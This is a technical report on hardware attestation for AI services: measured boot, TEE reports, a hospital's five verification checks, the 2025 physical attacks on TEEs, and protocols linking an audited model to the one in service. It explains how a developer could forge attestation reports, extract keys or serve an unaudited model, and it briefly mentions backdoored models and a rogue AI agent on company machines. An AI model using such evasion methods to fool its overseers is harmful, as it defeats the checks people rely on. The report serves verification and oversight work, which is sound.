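During a measured start-up, each program sends the hash of the next one to the TPM before starting it. The first program is a small piece of code from the manufacturer, and nothing measures it. The Trusted Computing Group defines a root of trust as a component whose misbehaviour nobody can detect, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's reputation and on whatever outside experts have found.

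A TPM also collects no measurements itself and only records what other components send it, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. An attacker could connect a genuine TPM to a computer that sends it the hashes of trusted software while running something else. The specification therefore provides for a second certificate, usually from the computer's manufacturer, certifying that this TPM is properly attached to this machine.

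### The register update

The TPM keeps measurements in registers that software can't set directly. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain that software can only submit a hash, which the chip combines with the register's existing contents:

new value = H(old value ∥ measurement)

If the register starts at zero and three components have measurements *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, the register's final value is H(H(H(0 ∥ *m*₁) ∥ *m*₂) ∥ *m*₃), where H is the hash function and ∥ joins two strings end to end.

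A toy hash function illustrates the effect. It writes two two-digit numbers side by side, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. In this example, the bootloader's measurement is 23, the kernel's is 41 and the application's is 80. The register starts at 00, and the bootloader changes it to 23, because 0023 is less than 97. The kernel then gives 2341, which leaves a remainder of 13, and the application gives 1380, which leaves 22. The table compares this with two irregular start-ups.

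| Start-up | After first component | After second | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader 23, kernel 41, application 80 | 23 | 13 | 22 |
| Same order, but an altered kernel measures 42 | 23 | 14 | 25 |
| Original components, but the kernel comes before the bootloader | 41 | 49 | 33 |

Both irregular start-ups end on the wrong value. Adding the measurements would have revealed the altered kernel but not the changed order, since 23 + 41 equals 41 + 23. Order matters because a program that starts before the security software can interfere with it.

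The altered kernel can't erase its own measurement, but it sends the next one and could send a false value. With the toy function, it could send 77 instead of 80, since 1477 leaves a remainder of 22, the expected final value. With SHA-256, finding such a number would take about 2^256 (roughly 10^77) attempts, far beyond any computer.

The verifier can't tell from the final value alone which component changed, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of each measurement. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log. If the result matches the signed register value, the log is accurate and the verifier can check its entries one by one. The log needs no protection of its own, because a false entry would change the result.

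### Six building blocks

The main systems differ in what they measure and whose root the verifier has to accept.

| System | What it measures | Whose root |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | Firmware, bootloader and operating system, as submitted by the software that starts them | The TPM's maker, and the computer's maker for the attachment |
| DICE | Each layer of firmware inside a device | The device's maker |
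| Intel TDX | A virtual machine's initial contents, then whatever its software adds to four further registers | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine's initial memory, page by page | AMD |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The image from which an isolated virtual machine starts, with separate values for its kernel and application | Amazon |
| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | The GPU's firmware and security settings | NVIDIA |

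The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a Trusted Computing Group standard that needs no separate security chip. At start-up, the device combines a built-in secret with the hash of its first layer of firmware to produce a new secret, then hides the original until the next restart. The first layer derives its keys from the new secret. It also hashes the second layer, creates a key for it and signs a certificate that contains the hash. Altering the first layer changes its keys, so they no longer match the maker's certificate, and altering a later layer changes the hash in that layer's certificate. The chain of certificates is therefore also the start-up record. NVIDIA (2026) uses this standard for security chips in its networking products and allows only attestation certificates under its own root.

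Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. AMD's security processor computes the measurement in nearly the same way as the TPM, hashing the previous value together with each page of memory and a description of the page. Intel's processor first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. A small isolated program from Intel then checks this report and signs a version that other machines can check.

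A launch measurement omits anything the virtual machine loads later. If the initial memory contains only start-up firmware, that firmware must measure the operating system and the application in turn. Intel's extra registers record these later measurements. For AMD's system, Powell suggests running a software TPM inside the virtual machine and using the processor's report to authenticate the TPM's key. A developer can also put a hash of the whole disk into the initial memory and have the kernel reject any disk block that doesn't match.

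Amazon both makes and operates Nitro Enclaves. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), there is some protection when different companies make the chip and operate the cloud, because the two would have to collude. The paper adds that this separation is disappearing as cloud companies make more of their own chips.

Buyers should also check what kind of statement a product signs. Unmitigated Risk's *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* distinguishes two kinds of attestation: those about where a key came from and how a device protects it, and those about which code is running. An auditor's signing device might prove that it generated the auditor's key internally. That is useful evidence about the auditor's signature, but it doesn't tell the hospital what software is on the AI company's server.

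### Joining the processor's report to the GPU's

Large models do most of their calculations on graphics processing units (GPUs). The main processor's report can show that the virtual machine is sound without covering the GPU that will receive the patient records. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several separately attested parts a composite device. Each part produces its own evidence, and a lead part collects this evidence and passes it to the verifier.

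On a server with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, software inside the virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the GPU using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a common industry protocol. It checks the GPU's certificate against NVIDIA's root, requests a signed report on the firmware and compares the report with values that NVIDIA publishes. The session's keys then encrypt the data passing between the virtual machine and the GPU. According to the Trusted Computing Group, this encryption ends inside the virtual machine, so the operator's software carries the traffic but cannot read it.

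The hospital can ask for both the processor's report and the GPU's and examine each, or it can examine only the processor's report and let the virtual machine check the GPU. The second way is simpler, and it is still sound if the processor measured the code that checks the GPU. But the hospital then depends on that code to reject old GPU firmware, so someone must have read the code.

Two valid reports don't prove that the chips are working together. An operator could obtain a report from a genuine GPU in one rack and connect the virtual machine to an imitation in another. The virtual machine can prevent this by accepting only a GPU that sets up the session with its certified key. It can also place a hash of the GPU's report in a free field of the processor's report, so the processor's signature covers both. A model spread over eight GPUs needs eight such checks, since a single imitation would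 be enough to leak the data.

The GPU's report does not normally cover the AI model's weights, so software in the virtual machine has to hash them before loading them. A later section explains how to tie that hash to an audit.

### The five checks

The hospital's computer carries out the following procedure, here for a server with an AMD processor.

1. It sends a fresh random number, known as a nonce, which the service must include in the signed report. Without a nonce, the operator could save a valid report in January, install different software in February and go on sending the January report.
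2. It follows the certificates from the chip's key to AMD's root, then checks the report's signature. AWS tells its customers to fetch the chip's certificate from AMD's key server, using the chip number and firmware version in the report. If the hospital skipped this check, the operator could write any report on a laptop and sign it with a key made a minute earlier. The hospital must get AMD's root from a source other than the operator, or the operator could supply a false root with the false report.
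3. It confirms that AMD has not revoked the certificates and that the chip's firmware is recent enough. Otherwise it might accept a chip with a published flaw, or a report signed with a key that someone has extracted, a problem for the next section.
4. It compares the measurements with reference values, the values it expects from approved software, and reads the security settings. Without this comparison, the hospital would know only that a genuine, up-to-date chip was running something. One setting records whether the operator may use debugging commands, which can expose the virtual machine's memory.
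5. It confirms that its encrypted connection ends inside the virtual machine. The service creates a key pair there and puts H(nonce ∥ public key) in the report's 64-byte free field. The hospital computes the same hash from its own nonce and the key used for the connection. If it didn't, the operator could forward a genuine report from an honest machine while the patient records went to another.

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) has the relying party check only the maker's signature, the measurement and the nonce. All three checks could pass even if the operator forwarded another machine's report, because the operator can forward the nonce too. The fifth check prevents this, but it depends on the fourth because software inside the virtual machine fills in the free field. Malicious software could put the right hash there and then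 send the private key to the operator.

#### What a nonce leaves open

A matching nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the hospital sent the number. The measurements may be older, as Birkholz and colleagues warn, because the machine could have taken them when it started weeks earlier. The software could also change a moment after the chip signs. A hospital that keeps a connection open for days should therefore repeat the request from time to time.

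Timestamps would be simpler, but many TEEs have no trustworthy internal clock, and the operator controls the external one. A service with millions of users may also find it burdensome to produce a report for each. Birkholz and colleagues describe a compromise in which a separate party regularly sends everyone a new identifier. With a new identifier every five minutes, one report could serve every customer in that period. Customers would have to trust the sender and accept reports that could be slightly more than five minutes old.

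#### Patch status on AMD's chips

An AMD chip derives its signing key from its secret and the version numbers of four pieces of its own software, and AMD issues a certificate for that combination. Old firmware can't produce the key for a newer version, so it can't be passed off as new. Powell notes that an operator may have the chip report an older version than the one it is running, to make updates smoother, but never a newer one.

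An operator can also install new firmware provisionally and later go back to the old version. AMD's report therefore includes a committed version, which is the oldest one the operator can return to. The hospital should check this version against its minimum. Otherwise, an operator could run patched firmware during the check and restore the flawed version afterwards.

Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* describes reports signed with a second key, which the operator obtains from AMD and loads into the chip. AMD issues such keys to cloud providers, so the certificate identifies the provider instead of a particular chip. This hides how the provider arranges its machines, but customers can't use that certificate to accept only certain chips.

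Operators have reasons to resist strict rules. The Trusted Computing Group observes that one faulty attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected, and that a large AI computer may sit idle if too many parts fail the check. Whoever sets the minimum version will face pressure to allow exceptions, and the hospital should at least know who can grant them.

#### How well the checks catch tampering

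In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested several of these checks on Nitro Enclaves. Their enclave ran an open-source guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's inputs and replies, and signed a hash of each exchange. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, and each time the measurement did not match the expected value. They altered a random byte of the attestation in 100 trials and the agent's reply in another 100, and the checks caught every change.

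These results confirm that the program worked as designed, but they don't show whether it would withstand a skilled attacker, who would look for flaws in the hardware or in the enclave's code. In the experiment, verifying an attestation took about 5 milliseconds and producing one took about 98, so a service has little reason to skip checks to save time.

### Who supplies the reference values

RFC 9334, the attestation architecture document by Birkholz and colleagues, names each party by its role. The server is the attester because it produces the evidence. The hospital is the relying party. AMD and NVIDIA are endorsers because they vouch for their chips' ability to measure and sign. The verifier performs the five checks, and the reference value provider publishes the expected measurements. One organisation can have several roles, and a customer should find out which ones the AI company has.

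Few hospitals could act as their own verifier. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a proposed common format for endorsements and reference values, and the proposal's summary says it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise the evidence. A hospital would more likely hire a specialist and store the specialist's public key as a root.

There are two ways to involve the specialist. The server can send its evidence to the verifier, receive a signed result and show this to each customer, as a traveller shows a passport. Or the hospital can receive the evidence and forward it to the verifier, as an employer sends a job applicant's details for a background check. The passport method is faster and lets many customers use one result, but the result may be out of date. With a background check, the hospital chooses which verifier to ask and when, but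 has to wait if the verifier is unavailable. In either case the verifier could be careless or compromised, so Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party, such as the hospital, can first demand an attestation from the verifier.

The reference values come from several sources. AMD can say which firmware versions are current, and NVIDIA can do the same for its GPUs, but only someone who knows the AI service's software can supply the expected measurement of the virtual machine. If the AI company alone provides it, a match shows only that the company is running the software it claims to run. That software could still copy every patient record to a disk. The Trusted Computing Group similarly points out that if a government forces a cloud company to install compromised software, a hash gives no protection unless someone outside can interpret it.

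#### Reproducible builds

An independent reviewer can read the service's source code, but the processor measures the binary, the machine code compiled from it. Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different binaries, because compilers may insert the date or a folder name, or put files in a different order. The hashes then don't match, and the reviewer can't tell a harmless difference from a hidden addition.

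A reproducible build removes these differences. The developer fixes the versions of the compiler and all software libraries, the recorded date and the file order, so anyone who follows the instructions gets exactly the same binary and can compute the reference value independently. Jin and colleagues rely on this kind of comparison, in which the user calculates the expected measurement from the published code without having to accept the developer's figure.

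The program doesn't have to be public, because an auditor could build it on the developer's premises, compute the measurement and sign it. The hospital would then trust the auditor's reading of the code but wouldn't need to trust the developer's claim about which binary came from it. In the hospital's chain, auditor A would be the reference value provider.

Building a virtual machine reproducibly takes care, because the image includes an operating system and hundreds of libraries as well as the AI company's program. On AMD's system, the expected value also depends on details such as the number of virtual processors, so the auditor may need to publish a value for each permitted configuration. Reproducible builds also don't expose a compromised compiler, because if it inserts a back door, everyone who uses it gets the same compromised binary. Building with a second, unrelated compiler can help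 detect this.

Frequent updates make it tempting to accept any software that carries a particular developer's signature instead of listing approved hashes. The Trusted Computing Group allows for this, since no manufacturer can know every program that will run on its machines. But a verifier that checks only the signer will accept whatever the developer signs, including old versions with known flaws. The specification therefore suggests that verifiers may need both the signer's identity and the hash. For an AI service, the auditor should sign the software as well as the developer, at least when it handles patient data or applies safety rules.

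### What a valid report establishes

If all five checks succeed, the hospital has good evidence that a genuine chip with acceptable firmware loaded particular software, and that its connection ends inside that software. In a design for AI-assisted decisions on research grants, Bicakci notes that an attestation can show which model and scoring rules a funding agency used on an application, but not that the score was fair.

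The report also describes what the machine loaded, which may differ from what it runs later. An attacker who exploits a bug in approved software can take control of it without changing the start-up measurements. In Jin and colleagues' guardrail system, the developer's private agent enters the enclave after the measurement, so nobody outside can see what the agent contains. If the measured program had a flaw that let the agent run commands, the agent could bypass the guardrail while the attestation remained valid. Jin and colleagues recommend admitting only agents that consist of written instructions, with no executable code.

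A user can confirm that a guardrail ran exactly as published, but the guardrail may still work poorly. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on examples from a collection of toxic conversations, and it identified 54% of the unsafe ones.

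## Whether hardware attestation holds when the developer owns the machine

The hospital's five checks all assume that the chip's signing key has never left the chip. This is fair for a cloud company that guards its buildings and has little reason to tamper with its customers' servers. The assumption is weaker when an AI developer owns the servers and offers their reports as proof of its good behaviour. The developer can open the machines whenever it likes, and it gains if a false report passes.

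### Protection designed for someone else

Chip makers designed confidential computing for companies that rent servers and don't want the cloud operator to read their data. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the industry's aim as keeping data secure "even from a 'super user' with direct access to the memory". But *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that chip makers still rely on the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware. Cloud customers can accept this because they have other protection. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, notes that a company renting from Google has a contract and can sue.

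Chip makers' documents exclude at least some physical attacks from the protection they promise. Intel said in 2021 that its server memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. AMD excludes physical attacks on SEV-SNP altogether. Nertney says NVIDIA's H100 GPU should withstand "basic" physical attacks, including devices that listen to memory traffic, but not "sophisticated" ones. But the H100 relies on the main processor to protect the virtual machine's memory, so NVIDIA's goal depends partly on Intel and AMD, and neither promises that level of protection.

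A dishonest cloud operator would want to steal a customer's secrets, but a developer that certifies its own conduct already has the weights and can usually read the prompts. The developer might instead want a report that names the audited model while a cheaper or unaudited one answers the customer.

### The attacks of autumn 2025

University researchers published three attacks on these chips in September and October 2025, all of which require physical access to the server. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and a group mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then TEE.fail. SGX, in the table below, is an older Intel system that isolates part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

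| Attack | Products | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | The ability to read and change protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An attestation key, and with it forged SGX reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX reports, and secret keys from inside protected software |

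KU Leuven says its attack needs only limited access to a server's motherboard. TEE.fail's low cost was a surprise because earlier researchers had estimated that comparable equipment cost about $170,000, so such attacks seemed to require a well-funded laboratory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. Its author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs and so has a stake in the subject.

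The WireTap group used a forged report to join the test version of the Secret Network blockchain, which then sent the group the secret from which it derives its other keys. The TEE.fail researchers took a key from an Intel machine with Intel's highest security status, "UpToDate". They could then sign any SGX or TDX report without using a TEE. Intel's verification procedure accepted one forged report with nonsense measurements.

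Chuang and colleagues got a chatbot application past NVIDIA's check without extracting a GPU's key. They presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, while the application's work ran without protection. Software in the virtual machine can tie the processor's and GPU's reports together, as the previous section described, but this fails if the processor's report is forged, because the forger can make it refer to any GPU.

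Chuang and colleagues describe extracting a signing key from software inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's chips, but not forging AMD's own reports. The hospital's AMD server could still be at risk, because an operator who obtained the private key that secures the hospital's connection could impersonate the service elsewhere and present a genuine attestation.

#### How the makers responded

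Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack works on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel had already declined to issue CVEs, the public identifiers for security flaws, for the two earlier attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Arm took the same position on its own design after Battering RAM, according to Red Hot Cyber. The researchers told Intel and AMD about Battering RAM in January and February 2025, so both companies had time to consider their answers.

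Intel has indicated that no software update can change the memory encryption in existing processors. The servers that AI companies bought in 2024 and 2025 will therefore remain vulnerable for as long as anyone uses them.

Some attacks require only control of the software that hosts the virtual machine, and the machine's owner also has that control. TDXRay, published in 2026, let researchers reconstruct the prompts that users had sent to a language model inside an encrypted TDX virtual machine. Another attack, T-Time, became public in October 2025. Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) concludes that the company's products were not directly affected, because they run on cloud providers that Flashbots trusts not to tamper with the host. A developer that hosts its own models controls the host itself, so it can't offer outsiders the same assurance.

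### Why one key matters more than one machine

Extracting a server's attestation key endangers more than that server's users, because the attacker can use the key to sign false reports on any computer. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that this allows an attacker to "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

A forger with a key extracted from an Intel server can produce a report that passes all five of the hospital's checks, so the hospital can't detect the forgery from the report alone. The forger signs after it receives the nonce, so the report is fresh. The certificates lead to Intel's root because the key is genuine, and the key's status is good because Intel doesn't know anyone has extracted it. The forger copies the approved measurement from the auditor's published list. It fills the free field with a hash of the nonce and the public key of its own unprotected connection.

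Intel could revoke the key, as a later section explains, but only after someone discovers the theft. A developer that took the key from its own server, unlike a company that was burgled, has every reason to keep quiet. Outsiders may also find little evidence of the forgery. Chrome could detect DigiNotar's false certificate because it already had a record of Google's keys, but the hospital has no independent record of what is running on the developer's server.

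A verifier can limit the damage by keeping a list of approved processors. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that Intel's reports can carry an identifier unique to each processor, which lets a verifier link a report to a known machine. If the verifier also notices when one processor appears to do the work of many, a developer that wants to fake 1,000 servers needs about 1,000 keys. At 15 minutes each, getting them would take one person 250 hours, or roughly six weeks of work. A large company could easily do this, but it would have to open far more machines, and probably involve more people, than if one key were enough.

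### The manufacturer as root

Even if nobody opens a server, the relying party has to trust the company that made the server's chips. That company can undermine an attestation by designing the chips poorly, using a careless or corrupt factory, or complying with a government's demands.

The weakness behind the 2025 attacks was partly a design choice. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger memory protection but covered at most 512 megabytes. Intel weakened this protection somewhat to cover up to a terabyte on servers. Other flaws were mistakes. In February 2025, Google's researchers reported that AMD had used an unsuitable hash function to check updates to its processors' internal instructions, which let attackers load altered ones. In March 2026, the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted a root key from Gemini Lake, an Intel chip for cheap computers.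 No update can replace that key because Intel built it into the hardware. Nobody has shown that the same method works on Intel's current server chips.

Outsiders can find such mistakes more easily if they can see the design. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), researchers had to piece together how NVIDIA's system works from scattered documents and experiments. The paper identifies one part of the driver as the system's only open-source component and offers reasoned guesses about parts the researchers could not test.

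The factory is harder still to examine. According to Nertney, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each H100 and destroys all other copies during manufacture. A relying party has to trust NVIDIA on this. An employee who kept copies could let someone forge reports without touching a server. Someone could also alter the hardware on its way to the data centre. Nertney describes checks that let a buyer detect tampering on delivery, but they don't help the hospital if the buyer is the developer it is trying to verify.

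Governments may be able to force a manufacturer to hand over its keys. The post on the Ethereum forum argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for the processors they ship, and that the United States could demand them in secret. The author admits that this is speculative. As evidence that secret demands are routine, the post cites the more than 11,000 national security letters that the US government issued in 2023, which demand records and forbid recipients to reveal the demand. The figure doesn't show that any chip maker has handed over a signing key, or that such a letter could oblige it to. A government that obtained a signing key could forge reports without the cloud company's help.

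A government may reject a hardware root of trust on suspicion alone. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA in the summer of 2025 over possible tracking functions in its H20 chips. NVIDIA denied that its GPUs contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and urged American policymakers not to require tracking or disabling features. If China and the United States agreed to limit certain AI systems, China would be very unlikely to accept attestation reports that rested only on NVIDIA's word, and the United States would probably reject reports that rested only on the word of a Chinese manufacturer.

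The problem is clearest when a developer makes its own chips. Google trains the Gemini models and also designs AI processors. If those processors supplied the attestation for Gemini, the company under examination would also be the root of the chain.

### Taking the machine out of the developer's hands

The most direct remedy is to have someone else hold the hardware. A developer that rents servers from an independent cloud company can't attach a device to one without getting past guards or recruiting the company's staff. According to the forum post, the large cloud companies' data centres have biometric locks and constant surveillance, and this kind of attack would be hard to carry out there without leaving traces or witnesses.

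A reader objected that the post first explains why TEEs can't be trusted against a government and then recommends trusting a few large cloud companies. The author replied that the companies' buildings solve the problem of physical access, but conceded that governments remain a problem. That seems right, and it matters for the choice of custodian. A hospital worried about a developer's honesty may be content with any reputable cloud company, but two governments checking each other would need a custodian that neither can instruct.

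#### Proof of location

The hospital also needs evidence that the server really is in the custodian's building. An ordinary TDX report doesn't provide it. The author of the forum post says he can start Google's published firmware on a machine in his basement and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre. Several schemes aim to fill this gap:

- Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro already supply a signature that ties the machine to their clouds. Google did so for a managed service that runs customers' software packages, but not for its ordinary confidential virtual machines when the post appeared.
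- *Proof of Cloud* (2025) presents a prototype that links a confidential virtual machine's report to a TPM in the same platform. The cloud company has certified the TPM, so the link shows whose platform it is.
- Intel has published a standard called Platform Ownership Endorsement, with which an operator signs the identifiers of the processors it controls. According to the post, the software tools were not yet available, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent.
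- An alliance that is also called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that a given processor is in a given provider's hands. They have to check each processor, which would be slow for a large AI company.

The signatures that cloud companies supply today don't work across providers, Flashbots observes, so a verifier has to handle each cloud separately.

All of these schemes were designed to rule out the possibility that the machine is in a stranger's garage, and they are much less useful when the developer has its own data centre. An endorsement would correctly show that the developer controls the processor, which is what worried the hospital. Intel advises relying parties to understand how well a platform is physically protected, and says owners can use their certificates to show which platforms they control. For an endorsement to help the hospital, someone other than the developer has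 to both sign it and control access to the machine.

A custodian could guard the hardware inside the developer's building by locking the server racks, recording every entry and accompanying the developer's technicians when they replace parts. The custodian would have to start before the developer first had access to the chips, since a key extracted earlier would remain useful. Intel's standard helps somewhat with used machines, because a factory reset gives the processor a new identifier. A custodian can then endorse the new identifier, and verifiers can reject reports under the old one.

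#### Seals and inspections

In the late 1990s IBM sold a small tamper-proof security computer, the 4758, that erased its keys if anyone opened or drilled into its case. An AI server is harder to enclose because it needs a lot of power and cooling and its parts fail. A seal that records an opening is probably more practical than a case that destroys the keys, and it avoids losing an expensive machine to a false alarm, but it is useful only if someone independent inspects it.

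Inspections work much better with a list of approved processors. Suppose a developer has 10,000 sealed servers and inspectors examine a random 5% of them. If one extracted key is enough to deceive the verifier, the developer has to open only one server, and the inspectors have a 95% chance of missing it. If each false server needs its own key and the developer wants 100 of them, the chance that the inspectors miss all 100 is about 0.95^100, or 0.6%. These figures assume that opening a server always leaves a mark and that the developer can't repair the seals before the inspectors arrive. The short-notice inspections and destructive chip tests proposed for AAL-4 would make both assumptions more likely to hold.

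### Changing the chips

Better memory protection would address the cause. Intel says an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It doesn't claim the same for WireTap or TEE.fail, and TEE.fail affects both product lines. Chuang and colleagues want chip makers to stop using memory encryption that always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address, but they say that doing this for a terabyte of memory needs more research. NVIDIA already varies the encryption of messages between its H100 GPU and the processor, and checks them for tampering. It puts the GPU's own memory in the same package as the chip, which should make that memory harder to reach.

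Using several manufacturers is a good defence against a corrupt factory or a single government. If the verifier requires the same result from an Intel machine and an AMD machine, someone who can forge only Intel's reports will fail. This helps much less against an owner with physical access, because similar equipment works on both makes and both machines are in the same building. Guarding against the owner requires machines with different owners. If independent operators run the same job and compare the outputs, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. But sharing the weights among operators makes them harder to keep secret, as does putting them on several vendors' platforms. A developer might agree to this for a small sample of its work, but it is unlikely to hand its most valuable weights to several companies.

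Open designs would reduce the need to trust the manufacturer's account of its own product. The Trustless TEE Initiative is developing hardware with published designs and a way to inspect finished chips without destroying them. Inspection would still be necessary to check that the factory followed the published design. In one part of the project, the chip would regenerate its key from tiny physical variations in its silicon instead of storing it, and probing tends to destroy those variations. This part alone is a four-year programme, and the project's complete TEE still needs a feasibility study. Other researchers propose chips designed specifically to enforce rules on AI, which are discussed in the section on training.

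### What attestation still catches

Most deployment failures don't involve a developer secretly opening its own servers. Attestation still exposes careless mistakes, such as loading the wrong weights, if the processor measures the affected component. The engineer responsible has no motive to forge a report, and the developer will usually be glad to learn of the error.

Attestation also helps against attackers who lack physical access to the servers. A hacker who reaches the developer's network from abroad can't attach a device to a server's memory, and neither can an AI agent running without permission on the company's computers, a danger METR considered plausible in 2026. Attacks on the host software remain possible, but makers can sometimes fix those with updates, and the hospital's minimum firmware version then excludes unpatched machines.

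*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before she left for Apple in 2025. She called it a bad idea to treat the technology as a way to avoid trusting the host, because no layer of security has ever been bulletproof. She values it for making it too expensive to force a cloud company to disclose customers' data. She also argues that no cloud company would sensibly order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business. Attestation deters a dishonest developer in a similar way. A developer that could otherwise serve the wrong model and later call it a mistake would have to extract a key and forge reports, which requires equipment and at least one willing employee, and which would be very hard to explain to a court.

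Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a given year there is a 10% chance that a developer serves the wrong model by mistake and a separate 2% chance that it does so deliberately, with forged reports. If attestation catches nine in ten mistakes and none of the forgeries, the total risk falls from about 12% to about 3%. The same evidence can therefore be valuable to one relying party and nearly useless to another. A hospital that mainly fears errors has removed three-quarters of its risk, but a regulator that suspects fraud still faces the full 2% and can reduce it only by finding out who has had access to the machines.

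## Showing that the model in use is the model that was audited

A hospital that accepts a server's attestation knows which software the server loaded. It also knows from auditor A's certificate that the model with hash H obtained result R. But it doesn't know whether the server is running that model, because the chip measures the software at start-up and the weights are usually loaded later. Some mechanism has to carry H from the audit to the server.

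### What a publisher's signature proves

The weakest way to link the model in use to the audited model is for the publisher to sign its model. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, configuration settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry format in which the publisher covers all these files with one signature by signing a list of their hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and compare them with the list.

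According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), software can hash the files of a large model in parallel, then hash the list of those hashes. The resulting hash would be a better H for A's certificate than a hash of the weights alone, because it would also change if someone altered the settings or the tokenizer.

Publishers can sign with a long-lived key, but anyone who steals it can sign anything. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends signing without one. The training system logs in under its usual identity, and Sigstore's certificate authority gives it a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, where the publisher can spot a signature it did not authorise. The log helps only if someone watches it, and an intruder who takes over the publisher's login can still get a genuine certificate.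 OMS also accepts self-signed certificates, but a stranger cannot tell from these who holds the key.

NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. A signature added during upload can't reveal earlier changes to the model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends one signature at the end of training and another at publication, since an insider could tamper with the model in between.

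A valid signature protects the user against a dishonest download site, but not against a dishonest publisher. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) points out that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour triggered by a rare input. A publisher that trained a backdoor into its model would sign the model like any other. The coalition says that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". That seems wrong, since a valid signature on a faulty model is good evidence of who released it.

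The hospital can't check the model's files because it uses the model over the internet and doesn't have them. The AI company could keep a correctly signed model on its disk and answer the hospital's questions with a different one.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl and colleagues close this gap by running both the audit and the service inside TEEs. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and test data, which together have the hash T. Each later step begins by starting an enclave, which is an isolated virtual machine, from a published software image. The enclave creates a new key pair, and the chip attests to the image and the public key. The developer and the auditor check this attestation before encrypting anything to that key, so only the enclave can read what they send.

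1. **Preparation.** If the full model is too large for the audit enclave, the developer sends it to a preparation enclave, which makes a quantized copy. The enclave hashes both versions and publishes an attestation that links hash H of the original to hash Q of the copy.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends the copy to a second enclave, and the auditor sends the test. The enclave runs the test code in a sandbox, a further layer of isolation that stops the model or the test from interfering with the measurements. It then publishes a single overall result, R.
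3. **Service.** A third enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. The developer loads the full model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash is wrong. Users can then send encrypted prompts and receive an attestation with each reply.

The chip signs the measurements of the software image every time. The table shows what else each attestation binds together.

| When the chip signs | What it signs | What others can conclude |
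|---|---|---|
| Start of preparation and of audit | The new public key | Only this enclave can read files encrypted to the key |
| End of preparation | H and Q | The published software made the copy from the original |
| End of audit | Q, T and R | The test with hash T gave the copy result R |
| Start of service | The new public key and the two attestations above | The service is tied to the audited model |
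| Each reply | H, the prompt, the reply and R | The model with hash H gave this reply to this prompt |

The hospital can follow the hashes backwards from the reply to H, from H to Q through the preparation attestation, and from Q to T and R through the audit attestation. If the hash that should link two neighbouring attestations differs between them, the chain is broken.

The third row describes the protocol's intended behavior, but in the detailed listing from Schnabl and colleagues, the chip signs only Q and T, and R is published separately. Anyone building the system should include R in the signed data, because otherwise someone could place a better score beside a genuine attestation. The listings also omit protection against replayed messages, so a real service would need the nonce from the hospital's five checks.

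The hospital can't tell from the hash T what the test contains. The attestation proves that a test with this hash ran, but the test might consist of a single easy question. Auditor A therefore has to sign a statement that T is the hash of its test and explain what R means. A's signature links the hardware chain to the institutional chain, and the hospital can trace it back through supervisor S to the accreditation body N.

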